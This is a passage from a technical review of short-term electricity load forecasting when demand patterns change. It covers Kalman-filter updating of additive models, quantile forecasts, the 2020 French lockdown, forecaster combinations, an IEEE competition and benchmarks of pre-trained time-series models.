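$$y_t = \theta_t^\top f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where ε<sub>t</sub> is noise with variance σ² and η<sub>t</sub> is a random change in the coefficients with covariance *Q*. The filter tracks an estimate of the coefficients and the uncertainty of that estimate. For a single coefficient θ with variance *P* and an effect of size *f*, the update is

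$$K = \frac{P f}{P f^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + K\,(y - \theta f), \qquad P \leftarrow (1 - K f)\,P + Q$$

The forecast error is *y* − θ*f*, and *K* determines how much the error adjusts the coefficient. *K* is larger when the coefficient is more uncertain relative to the noise.

Suppose the coefficient is 1.0, the effect is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The forecast is 1.0, but the observed load is 0.8, so the error is −0.2.

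| Variance before the observation | *K* | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 |

The observation also reduces the variance, from 0.04 to 0.008 in the first case. If *Q* is zero, the variance keeps shrinking and the filter reacts less and less to new observations. If *Q* is 0.032, the variance returns to 0.04 before the next observation, and *K* stays at 0.8. In the second case, a *Q* of 0.0005 keeps *K* at 0.2.

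*Q* therefore sets the balance between fast reaction and stability. If the load has permanently fallen to 0.8, a filter with *K* = 0.8 makes 80% of the correction after one day, while one with *K* = 0.2 takes eight days to correct that much. If the load fell to 0.8 for only one day, the next day's forecast is 16% too low with the fast filter and 4% too low with the slow one.

Because the shapes of the effects are frozen, the filter can only rescale them. If more homes get electric heating, a larger coefficient on the temperature effect may be enough. But if people start to charge cars at eleven at night, rescaling the old time-of-day curve can't add the new peak.

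Once *Q* and σ² are known, updating takes little computation. For the whole British dataset, it took less than fitting the GAM once, although estimating the variances took more. For French load, *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) lists 1.7 seconds for a Kalman filter with *Q* = 0 and 215 seconds for Viking, a variant that also updates the variances.

### Results for Britain and seven American cities

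De Vilmarest and colleagues fitted a GAM to half-hourly net load from 2014 to 2018 in each of the fourteen British regions and tested it on the next three years. New load data arrived a day late. They compared the fixed model with three ways of updating it: retraining on the full history, a static Kalman filter with *Q* = 0, and a dynamic Kalman filter whose *Q* they estimated from the training data. The table gives the nRMSE across all regions.

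| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a week earlier | 0.691 | 0.710 | 0.737 |
| Fixed GAM | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 |
| GAM retrained yearly | – | 0.407 | 0.387 |
| GAM retrained daily | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 |
| Static Kalman filter | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 |

The fixed model lost most of its advantage over using last week's load as the forecast, while the dynamic filter stayed almost as accurate as before. Daily retraining was less accurate because it gave old and new data equal weight, and at the end of June 2020 the three months since the start of the pandemic made up only about 4% of the data. The static filter also weights all observations equally, because its coefficients are assumed to be constant, and it had nearly the same errors as daily retraining.

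The fixed model's nRMSE rose by 0.279 from 2019 to 2021. If the dynamic filter stands in for an up-to-date model, the loss from using an outdated model grew from 0.032 to 0.303. That accounts for 0.271 of the rise and leaves 0.008 for a harder task. If the daily retrained model is the reference instead, the outdated model accounts for 0.240 and the harder task for 0.039. Most of the rise therefore came from the outdated model, but the annual figures don't show what made it outdated. Wind and solar capacity grew while the pandemic changed people's habits, and both affected the errors for 2020 and 2021.

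The test that removes installed wind and solar capacity from the models' inputs comes closer to isolating the effect of growth in capacity, because it uses only 2019. Removing these inputs raised the fixed model's error by more than 10% but lowered the filtered model's by 0.4%. In the net-load formula *y* = *c* − *k*·*r*, the coefficient on sunshine *r* is −*k*, where *k* is solar capacity, so the filter can follow capacity as panels are installed. A forecaster with fast feedback may therefore manage without a register of installations. One year of gradual growth doesn't prove that this would also work after a sudden jump in capacity.

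The American data covers the daily load of Boston, Chicago, Houston, Kansas City, Los Angeles, New York and Philadelphia. In 2020, the fixed GAM was still more accurate than using the previous day's load as the forecast, with an nRMSE of 0.407 against 0.455. In 2021 it was much less accurate than that baseline, with 0.666 against 0.464, even though the previous day's load was one of its inputs. One possible cause is its trend term, which a fixed model extrapolates further beyond the training data as time passes. The GAM retrained daily scored 0.214 in 2021, and the dynamic filter scored 0.198.

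### Updating quantile forecasts

Grid operators also need to know how far the load may depart from the forecast. A fixed quantile model becomes unreliable when the regime changes, and the forecaster can correct it with small steps that reduce the pinball loss. In the simplest case, the forecast is a single number, and after each observation it moves by

$$\hat{y}_q \leftarrow \begin{cases} \hat{y}_q + \alpha\, q & \text{if } y > \hat{y}_q \\ \hat{y}_q - \alpha\,(1-q) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}_q \end{cases}$$

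where α is the step size. For the 0.9 quantile and a step size of 10 kW, the forecast rises by 9 kW after a load above it and falls by 1 kW after a load below it. These movements balance when the load exceeds the forecast one time in ten, which is what a 0.9 quantile should achieve. De Vilmarest and colleagues apply the same kind of step to the coefficients of a regression, so that the quantiles can also depend on inputs such as wind speed and the time of day.

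The step size involves the same compromise as *Q*, and the best value can change over time. In the American cities, 0.01 was the best of four step sizes in 2020, and 0.001 was best in 2021. The study therefore runs nine step sizes at once and averages their forecasts, weighting each by how well it has done so far. In both years, the weighted combination was better than any of the four step sizes alone.

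The next table gives the error of the quantile forecasts in 2021. This error is the sum of the pinball losses at many quantile levels, divided by the mean absolute error of a forecast that always predicts the average load.

| Mean forecast | Quantiles | Britain | American cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | Fixed | 0.454 | 0.539 |
| Kalman filter | Normal distribution from the filter | 0.222 | 0.123 |
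| Kalman filter | Fixed | 0.217 | 0.391 |
| Fixed GAM | Updated | 0.216 | 0.097 |
| Kalman filter | Updated | 0.209 | 0.094 |

With updated quantiles, forecasts from a fixed GAM were almost as good as those from a filtered one, because the quantile regression takes the GAM's forecast as an input and can correct its bias. In the American cities, fixed quantiles did badly even when the mean forecast was up to date.

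A quantile forecast is calibrated if the load stays below it as often as its level implies. In Britain, the fixed model was poorly calibrated, probably because its mean forecasts were biased. The normal distribution from the Kalman filter was much better calibrated, and updating the quantiles improved calibration further. But the study did not cover the extreme quantiles that determine British reserves. The load exceeds the 0.9995 quantile in about nine half-hours a year, far too few to correct a forecast quickly.

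Adaptive conformal intervals use a similar idea, and de Vilmarest and colleagues took their combination of step sizes from work on these intervals. For a plain 90% conformal interval, the forecaster adds to and subtracts from the forecast a distance that 90% of recent errors did not exceed. The adaptive version changes this percentage after every outcome. With a step of 0.01, the percentage rises from 90% to 90.9% if the load was outside the interval, or falls to 89.9% if it was inside. Over a long period, about 10% of loads fall outside the interval even if the regime changes. But most of these misses could come on cloudy afternoons and hardly any at night, so the 10% may not hold in the hours that matter most.

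### Choosing the model and its updating speed

The British and American results end in 2021, but newer work builds on the same method. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) starts from a Kalman-updated GAM and adds a correction for forecast horizons other than 24 hours.

In *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of the GAM's effects and of *Q*. Their search keeps a population of candidate models, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and drops the worst. They fitted the models to French demand from 2017 to 2020, excluding the lockdowns, compared them on 2021 and 2022, and tested the best one on 2023 and 2024.

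| Model | RMSE, fixed | RMSE, with Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Built by experts | 4,397 MW | 3,364 MW |
| Effects chosen by an earlier search program | 4,240 MW | 5,976 MW |
| Effects chosen by the new search, *Q* afterwards | 4,290 MW | 4,320 MW |
| Effects and *Q* chosen together | – | 1,552 MW |

Continuous updating helped only when *Q* suited the model. It made the earlier program's model much worse, and the best result came from a joint search over the effects and *Q*. But the 54% improvement over the experts' model probably overstates the benefit of the joint search. Das and colleagues set *Q* for the other models using data up to 2020, while the joint search could try values of *Q* on data from 2021 and 2022, when conditions were closer to those of the test years.

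### What updating requires

Updating depends on how soon the forecaster learns the actual load. In the French test, the model received data each Monday that ran through the previous Friday, then forecast a whole week. The coefficients were between two and nine days behind, yet the best model had an average error of only 2.2%. A delay like this matters less when demand changes over months than when it changes overnight.

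In other fields, outcomes can be slow and expensive to obtain. Engineers may have to investigate a computer failure before labeling it, so Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used detectors that monitor only the model's inputs. These detectors can miss concept drift. On one dataset, such a detector never triggered retraining, although retraining would have raised accuracy by at least 4%.

The outcomes also have to be accurate. In the worked example, the fast Kalman filter would transfer 80% of a meter fault into its coefficient, and the next forecast would be wrong even if the meter had recovered. If the grid operator cuts customers off during a shortage, the meters record less than people wanted to use, and a model that learns from those readings will forecast too little demand for the next cold day. The detector at ING also needed an unbroken series, so Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues joined the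 data on either side of each gap. They warn that many gaps could set off false alarms.

Continuous updating needs feedback that is frequent compared with the pace of change. A British region produces 48 readings a day, enough to correct a filter many times while solar capacity grows by a few percent. With monthly readings, a forecaster would have only three after a quarter, and couldn't easily tell a lasting change in demand from a cold spell.

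Finally, someone has to bear the consequences of errors made before the model adapts. In the DDM example, the old model makes seven bad forecasts before retraining starts. A grid operator can usually cover such errors by paying for reserve power. The delay is acceptable only if the errors are small enough for the reserves to cover and do no lasting damage before the model is corrected.

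## Sudden changes with little or no new data

Retraining and filtering both rely on the outcomes of recent forecasts. A new regime has no such outcomes on its first day and few for weeks afterwards. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, its forecasters had eight years of records, none of them from a lockdown.

An operator can correct the forecast by hand. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) suggests doing this with a model that adds up separate effects. When people stop commuting, the operator can keep the temperature effect and change the weekly pattern, raising weekday load in residential districts and lowering it in commercial ones. The operator can then use the first few days of errors to decide how large the corrections should be. The French lockdown allows a comparison of more systematic methods.

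### The French lockdown of March 2020

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied France's half-hourly national load. All three worked for EDF, the main French electricity supplier, which relies on generalized additive models (GAMs) for its forecasts. They fitted a separate GAM for each half-hour of the day to data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs included temperature, day of the week, time of year, and the load one day and one week earlier. They used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so all the errors would be somewhat larger in practice.

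The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but the study's lockdown period starts on 16 March because people had already changed their behaviour. The table gives the MAPE before the lockdown, in its first month, and from then until 7 June.

| Forecaster | 1 Sept – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
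| Static Kalman filter with break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM with Italian correction | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian correction, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without the Saturday forecaster | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday forecaster | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

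The fixed GAM kept forecasting too much load, even though the previous day's load was one of its inputs. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the load is normally 100 on weekdays, 90 on Saturdays and 80 on Sundays, and the model multiplies the previous day's load by a factor for each day of the week. The factor for Monday is 100/80 = 1.25. During the lockdown every day resembles a Saturday, with a load of 90, but the model still multiplies Sunday's load by 1.25 and forecasts 112.5 for Monday. The same error will recur every Monday until someone changes the factor.

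### Faster updating after a known break

Obst and colleagues chose the dynamic Kalman filter's *Q* using pre-lockdown data, when the coefficients changed slowly, so the filter was slow to react. The filter still cut the error in the first month from 4.83% to 3.66%.

They then gave the filter the date of the break. On that date only, they added a large amount to the variance of the coefficients, so that the next few observations would count for much more. In the earlier example with a steady *K* of 0.2, the coefficient's variance was 0.0025 and the noise variance 0.01. Adding 1 to the coefficient's variance raises *K* to 0.99 for the first observation, after which it falls to 0.51, 0.36 and 0.29 on the following days and gradually returns to 0.2. The filter's estimate reaches the new level almost at once, then becomes stable again.

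With the break, the error was 2.73% for the dynamic filter and 2.79% for the static filter, which has *Q* = 0. Without the break, the static filter's error was 4.81%. A single well-timed reset therefore helped more than continuous drift.

The benefit of a reset may not last. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* tested the same methods on a city's load in early 2021, with filters reset at 1 March 2020. For a GAM with a static filter, the reset raised the mean absolute error from 17.0 to 28.4 MW. This is probably because a static filter weights every day after the reset equally, so the unusual spring of 2020 still made up a large part of its data the following winter. With a dynamic filter, the reset lowered the error from 15.3 to 14.3 MW.

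To change the shapes of the GAM's curves as well as their size, Obst and colleagues used fine-tuning, which starts from the old coefficients β and adjusts them in small steps:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha \nabla L(\beta)$$

Here *L* is the sum of squared errors on the new data, ∇*L* is its gradient, and α is the step size. Each forecast used between 50 and 100 steps. Fitting a new GAM from scratch would not have worked, because a month of lockdown gives each half-hourly model only 31 observations to estimate dozens of coefficients. With few steps, coefficients that have little effect on the new errors stay close to their old values.

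Most of the change was in the coefficients on past load. The coefficient on the previous day's load fell for working days, especially Monday, and rose for Saturday, as expected from the simplified model. Fine-tuning had an error of 2.78% in the first month, about the same as the filters with a break.

### Borrowing the change from Italy

Neither a reset nor fine-tuning can improve the first forecast of a new regime, because both need at least one outcome. But Italy had gone into lockdown on 9 March, a week before the French test period began. Obst and colleagues assumed that people in both countries would respond in similar ways, and transferred the change as follows:

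1. Fit a similar GAM to Italian load from 2015 to 2019.
2. Fine-tune it on Italian data from 28 February 2020 onwards.
3. Subtract the old Italian coefficients from the new ones.
4. Multiply the differences by the ratio of French to Italian consumption, and add them to the French coefficients.

They left out the effect of the time of year, which differs too much between countries.

On 16 and 17 March, the corrected model had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed GAM and 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break. The Italian data reduced the fixed model's error by about a third before French data could contribute much.

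The advantage was short-lived. Italian data was a good guide to the start of the French lockdown, but Italian consumption then recovered faster than French consumption, and the corrected model followed the Italian pattern. Between 16 April and 7 June its error was 6.09%, nearly twice that of the fixed GAM. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data prevented this and reduced the error to 1.72%.

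Recovery is also a problem after smaller events. *ElecLoad* (2026) proposes an AI agent that adjusts load forecasts for several events at once, because the effects of one event may not have faded when the next begins.

### Treating every day as a Saturday

During the lockdown, the daily load curves in France and Italy resembled those of an ordinary Saturday. Obst and colleagues therefore added a forecaster that used the regular GAM but labelled every day as a Saturday.

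On its own, this forecaster was worse than the fixed GAM, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. Its forecasts were too low, probably because it applied the usual drop from Friday to Saturday to a load that had already fallen. In the simplified model, the factor for Saturday is 90/100 = 0.9, so if every day has a load of 90, the Saturday forecaster predicts 0.9 × 90 = 81.

Forecasters can also train models on weekend data from before a sudden change. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained three neural networks on New York data from before the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020, first on all days and then on weekends only. They tested the networks on the ten weeks after the order.

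| Network | Trained on all days | Trained on weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4.48% | 4.04% |
| LSTM | 5.32% | 3.85% |
| GRU | 4.85% | 4.13% |

Weekend training lowered the MAPE of all three networks, but none returned to its level from before the order, when their MAPEs were between 2.78% and 3.22%. A forecaster could have prepared these networks before the new regime began.

Wang and Wang also added each new week of data as it arrived, which made the LSTM slightly worse, at 4.26%. They then replaced the weather inputs with data on people's movements. They report a slight improvement over their benchmark, but that benchmark is the LSTM trained on all days. The other two networks did worse with movement data than in their original versions. Movement data could not have helped in the first week, because the networks had no earlier examples of such a change to learn from. COVID-19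 case counts made the forecasts worse still.

### Combining forecasters

Obst and colleagues had eleven candidate forecasters besides the Saturday one, and no way of knowing in advance which would do best. They combined them in a weighted average:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j p_{j,t}\,\hat{y}_t^{\,j}$$

The weights *p* are never negative and add up to one. An algorithm called ML-Poly recalculates them from past results. In the form given by Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, each forecaster has a score

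$$R_j = \sum_s 2\,(\hat{y}_s - y_s)(\hat{y}_s - \hat{y}_s^{\,j})$$

where the sum runs over past forecasts. Forecasters with a negative score get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their scores. A forecaster's score rises when moving the combined forecast towards its own would have reduced the error.

Suppose the combined forecast is 56 GW and the actual load is 50 GW.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Error (actual − forecast) | Added to score |
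|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 57 GW | −7 GW | 2 × 6 × (56 − 57) = −12 |
| Updated GAM | 55 GW | −5 GW | 2 × 6 × (56 − 55) = 12 |
| Saturday forecaster | 41 GW | 9 GW | 2 × 6 × (56 − 41) = 180 |

The Saturday forecaster has the largest error but gains the most, because it is the only one whose forecast is too low. No weighted average of the two GAMs can fall below 55 GW. With 40% of the weight on the Saturday forecaster and 30% on each GAM, the combined forecast is exactly 50 GW. If the Saturday forecaster's weight grows so much that the combined forecast becomes too low, its score falls again.

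The French results follow this pattern. In the first month of lockdown, the combination without the Saturday forecaster had an error of 3.01%, worse than the best single forecaster, because the other forecasters tended to overestimate load. Adding the Saturday forecaster cut the error to 2.54%, the lowest of any method. In the second period, when the other forecasters had largely corrected their bias, including it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

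The 2.54% figure benefits from some hindsight, because Obst and colleagues designed the Saturday forecaster after seeing the lockdown load curves. An operator might have had the same idea by 16 March from a week of Italian data, but would have had to act on it at once.

Wang and colleagues correct shared bias in another way. They used seven models trained on French data up to 2018, without retraining them. They then ran 16 regressions that learn from recent results how to combine the seven forecasts. These regressions can use negative weights and add a constant. If all seven forecasts are about 6 GW too high, a constant of −6 GW corrects the error, even with no low forecast to offset it.

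The regressions differ in how quickly they discount old data, with nominal memories from 20 to 5,000 days and one that does not discount old data at all. ML-Poly combines them with the original forecasts. The method does not need the date of the lockdown. Its RMSE on daily load was 34.7% lower than that of a combination of the seven models alone, but this figure covers two years, of which the first lockdown made up only 56 days. The regressions also still need some outcomes before they can correct anything.

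*Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) improved forecasts of French national load during the pandemic by combining forecasters, including some built on regional data.

### The IEEE competition

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition that tested how well such methods work some months after a break. Entrants forecast the hourly load of an unnamed city for 30 days from 18 January 2021. They received a new day of data after each submission, as a working forecaster would.

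The benchmark repeated the load from the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Of the twenty teams that finished, ten did worse than the benchmark, and only nine beat it by a statistically significant margin. The leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists a mean absolute error of 10.84 MW for the winners, about 1% of the city's average load, and 15.52 MW for the benchmark. The winners' error was therefore 30% lower, a skill score of 0.30.

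The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, extended the method of the French lockdown study. They used Kalman filters to update an autoregressive model, a linear regression, a GAM and the last layer of a small neural network. They corrected each forecast using the errors of the latest available hours, then combined the results with ML-Poly. *Forecasting time series with constraints* breaks down the gain for the GAM and for a simplified version of the winning combination:

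| Version | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 48.3 MW |
| Fixed GAM, corrected with the latest errors | 22.7 MW |
| GAM updated by the Viking filter, with the same correction | 12.7 MW |
| Combination of all models | 10.9 MW |

The fixed GAM's error was three times the benchmark's, so most of the improvement came from adapting the model to recent data. Combining models reduced the error further.

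Human judgement made the winning entry slightly worse. The team kept changing its procedure during the competition, and for one day relied on a single model after a week of good results, which was too little evidence for choosing between models. With the original procedure, the error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW.

The third-place team varied its models by training them on histories of different lengths, from 28 days to about three years. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, explains that models with a short history adjust to recent changes, while those with a long one can learn annual patterns. In Ziel's example, the method selected five models, and their combined forecast had an error about 10% lower than the best single model's. One of the five tended to forecast too little load and another too much.

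*Forecasting time series with constraints* revisited the competition in 2025 with a model that lets the strength of each effect vary smoothly over time and finds the best fit directly with linear algebra. Its error was 9.9 MW, which is 9% below that of the simplified winning combination but only 6% below what the winners would have scored without their daily changes. The new model also had an advantage because the test set was already public, whereas the original entrants had to forecast days they hadn't seen.

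The competition does not show how well these methods handle the first days of a shock, because entrants had about ten months of data from after the break. Farrokhabadi and colleagues also caution that the methods may not be robust to a different event.

### The energy-saving winter of 2022–2023

France had another large drop in demand after electricity prices reached a record in the summer of 2022 and the government asked people to save energy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) estimates that from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, load was 10.6% lower than normal for the temperature and time of year. Unlike the lockdown, this change had no obvious starting date. Load began to fall in early September, and the study identified 10 October as the main break only in retrospect.

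Doumèche and colleagues tested whether mobile-phone data would improve load forecasts. The operator Orange supplied anonymous counts of people in 101 areas of France. The researchers used these to build a work index, which counts people who regularly spend the day in an area but don't sleep there. The table compares forecasts from September 2022 to February 2023 with and without the phone data.

| Method | RMSE without | RMSE with | MAPE without | MAPE with |
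|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 2.3 GW | 2.17 GW | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Random forest | 2.5 GW | 2.0 GW | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.4 GW | 1.20 GW | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Combination of forecasters | 1.4 GW | 1.16 GW | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Including the work index as an input turns some concept drift into covariate shift, as including occupancy did in the earlier household example. Load rose with the index in much the same way on holidays as on ordinary days.

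But the index explains only part of what happened that winter. Adding it to the fixed GAM lowered the MAPE by 0.2 percentage points, while updating the GAM with a Kalman filter lowered it by 1.6 points. One plausible reason is that people can save electricity at home without changing where they work. The data also takes a few days to prepare, and the study did not test forecasts with that delay.

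*Forecasting time series with constraints* did about as well without phone data, with an RMSE of 1.14 GW and a MAPE of 1.5%. Forecasters usually choose a model's settings using the months just before the test. This study instead used data from April and May 2020, during and just after the first lockdown, to choose the settings that control how fast the model adapts. The lockdown and the 2022 event had different causes, but both required fast adaptation, a need that forecasters could not have seen in data from the calm months before September 2022.

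### What made recovery possible

Only information from before the break or from somewhere else could improve the first forecasts. The Italian data and the old weekends helped because they came from similar situations. Forecasters need to check such precedents against outcomes as soon as these are available, since the Italian correction became harmful within weeks.

Most of the adaptation then came from daily load data. With each day's data, the filters updated their estimate of the new level, fine-tuning adjusted the weekly pattern, and the combination reweighted the forecasters. Knowing the date of the break sped this up in 2020. It mattered less in 2022, when load fell over several weeks and an ordinary dynamic filter could keep up fairly well.

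The combination also needed forecasters with different biases, and someone has to build and maintain them before anyone knows which will be useful. Farrokhabadi and colleagues warn that large combinations take staff time and computing power for a small gain in accuracy, though protection against future disruptions may justify them. Before the French lockdown, the combination was slightly less accurate than the dynamic Kalman filter alone, with an error of 1.28% compared with 1.26%.

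## Pre-trained forecasting models that adjust from recent data

A time-series foundation model can adjust to new load data without the coefficient changes that retraining and filtering make. Its developers train one large neural network on many series from different fields. To predict a series outside that training data, a forecaster supplies its recent history, called the context, and the network returns a forecast while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

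Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, which ChandraMohan compared with simple baselines, are models of this kind. Chronos-2 is a Transformer trained on real series, such as electricity use, weather and web traffic, and on artificial ones. It also accepts inputs whose future values are known or forecast, such as holidays and temperature. TabPFN-TS treats each hour as a row in a table, with columns for the calendar, the weather and, for past hours, the load. Its underlying network was trained only on artificial tables.

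### How the context changes the forecast

Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, explain what TabPFN-TS approximates. Let *D* be the context, *x* the inputs for a future hour, and φ a process that could have produced the data. The forecast distribution is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\,p(\varphi \mid D)\,d\varphi$$

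This integral averages the forecasts of many possible processes, giving more weight to those that fit the context. In pre-training, the network learns to predict hidden values from visible ones on many artificial tasks, so it can forecast directly from the context without ever computing the integral.

Suppose a town's noon load falls from 100 to 80 MW. In the pre-training data, 70% of such drops lasted one day and 30% were permanent, and a second low day followed 5% of the one-day drops. After one day at 80 MW, the expected load is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 MW. A second day at 80 MW raises the probability of a permanent change to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90 and lowers the expected load to 82 MW.

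| Method | Forecast after one day at 80 MW | After two days |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 56 days, refitted daily | 99.6 MW | 99.3 MW |
| Kalman filter, *K* = 0.2 | 96 MW | 92.8 MW |
| Kalman filter, *K* = 0.8 | 84 MW | 80.8 MW |
| Pre-trained model | 94 MW | 82 MW |

Daily retraining refits the model to a window that still contains few of the new days. A Kalman filter with a constant gain *K* corrects the same share of every error. The pre-trained model instead adds the new day to its context and drops the oldest. It can adjust only slightly after one unusual day and much more after a second, but only if changes in its pre-training data resembled those in the new series. The percentages here are invented, and a real network only approximates the calculation.

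On the first day of the new regime, the pre-trained model still forecasts 100 MW, like the other models, because its context does not yet reflect the change.

### Accuracy on electricity load

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 54 energy datasets, including load, prices, and wind and solar output, with horizons of one to three days. It compares pre-trained models with random forests and XGBoost, which builds boosted decision trees. It divides RMSE by the average absolute value of the series, so its scores are not comparable with the nRMSE used so far. The table gives medians.

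| Model | All datasets | National and industrial load | Household load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 0.472 | 0.038 | 0.791 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 0.599 | 0.140 | 0.786 |
| XGBoost, one step at a time | 0.611 | 0.063 | 0.985 |
| XGBoost, all steps at once | 0.644 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.696 | 0.108 | 1.00 |

Another pre-trained model, TiRex-2, scored 0.474 overall, almost the same as Chronos-2. On household load, the advantage over XGBoost disappears when XGBoost forecasts all steps at once instead of using its own forecasts as inputs. Pre-training seems to help little where the load depends mostly on the habits of a few people.

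In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) compared Chronos-2 with stronger baselines, including a Transformer tuned for each dataset. They forecast load over the next 96 hours for the grid area of the German operator TransnetBW, for 200 low-voltage feeders in the same German state and for 287 Portuguese customers. They retrained the baselines every month for the two German datasets.

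The retrained Transformer was the most accurate model overall on both German datasets. Chronos-2 came second on the feeders; the Transformer was significantly better on 46% of them and Chronos-2 on 20%. For the whole grid area, Chronos-2 was much less accurate than the best models, mainly because of large errors around holidays. It was the most accurate model there at horizons of two to six hours, but its errors grew faster with the horizon than the Transformer's.

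Chronos-2 did better in a second study of the same 200 feeders. Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) also forecast four days ahead, at quarter-hourly resolution, in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*. Chronos-2 had a median absolute error of 3.84 kW, compared with 4.18 kW for a version of XGBoost, the best of six baselines.

The choice of comparison models probably explains much of the disagreement. Kaas and colleagues trained theirs on a single year of data and did not update them the following year. Their Temporal Fusion Transformer had an error of 5.77 kW, higher than the 5.32 kW error from simply averaging the same weekday over the previous four weeks. In Hertel and colleagues' test, the same type of network was among the four best models on these feeders. A forecaster with the staff to tune and retrain a model can therefore probably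 still match or beat Chronos-2 at this horizon.

Kaas and colleagues also measured the models' errors at peaks, which matter most to a feeder's operator. They defined a peak as any hour when average power exceeded 40% of the feeder's maximum. Chronos-2's error rose to 7.30 kW at consumption peaks and 8.79 kW at peaks in the power fed back into the grid. It still beat the baselines, but an average over all hours understates every model's error at peaks.

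Zero-shot forecasting saves training time but not always computing time. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 takes 11 minutes to produce a year of hourly forecasts for the single grid area, while the Transformer takes 2 hours 21 minutes, including its twelve trainings. For the 200 feeders, Chronos-2 takes 27 hours and the Transformer takes 19.

### Dependence on weather inputs

Without weather and calendar inputs, Chronos-2's error on the feeders rose from 3.84 to 4.81 kW, which is higher than XGBoost's error with those inputs. The extra error came around noon, when solar output depends on the clouds.

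Both feeder studies used weather data that would not be available four days ahead. In a study of heat load by Spoek and colleagues, replacing measured temperatures with forecasts raised Chronos-2's day-ahead error by 10%.

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tests day-ahead forecasts of hourly load over a year for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. It adds random noise to the future inputs, scaled to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each input. The table gives the MAPE for California, where the inputs were temperatures, solar generation and wind generation. TimesNet is a neural network trained only on the local data.

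| Future inputs | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72% | 2.55% | 3.08% |
| Exact | 2.47% | 2.13% | 2.40% |
| Noise at half the typical error | 2.76% | 2.32% | 2.43% |
| Noise at the typical error | 3.25% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
| Noise at five times the typical error | 5.65% | 3.75% | 3.72% |

When the weather inputs for future hours contained noise the size of a typical forecast error, zero-shot Chronos-2 did worse than it had with no future inputs. It evidently gave the noisy inputs too much weight. The noise was independent from hour to hour, whereas a real weather forecast tends to be wrong in the same direction for hours, so the exact figures may not carry over to real forecasts.

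### The large errors in Texas

Za'ter and Hodge reached a much less favourable verdict in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (April 2026). They tested five pre-trained models on day-ahead forecasts, using Texan data from 2018. Zero-shot errors across load, solar and wind ranged from 7.7% to over 14% of the peak value, which they consider far too high for grid operations. For load alone, the errors were 7.8% to 12.3%. Fine-tuning on data from 2017 reduced the load errors to between 2.8% and 3.1%, below the 3.6% and 3.8% of two conventional neural networks trained on the same year.

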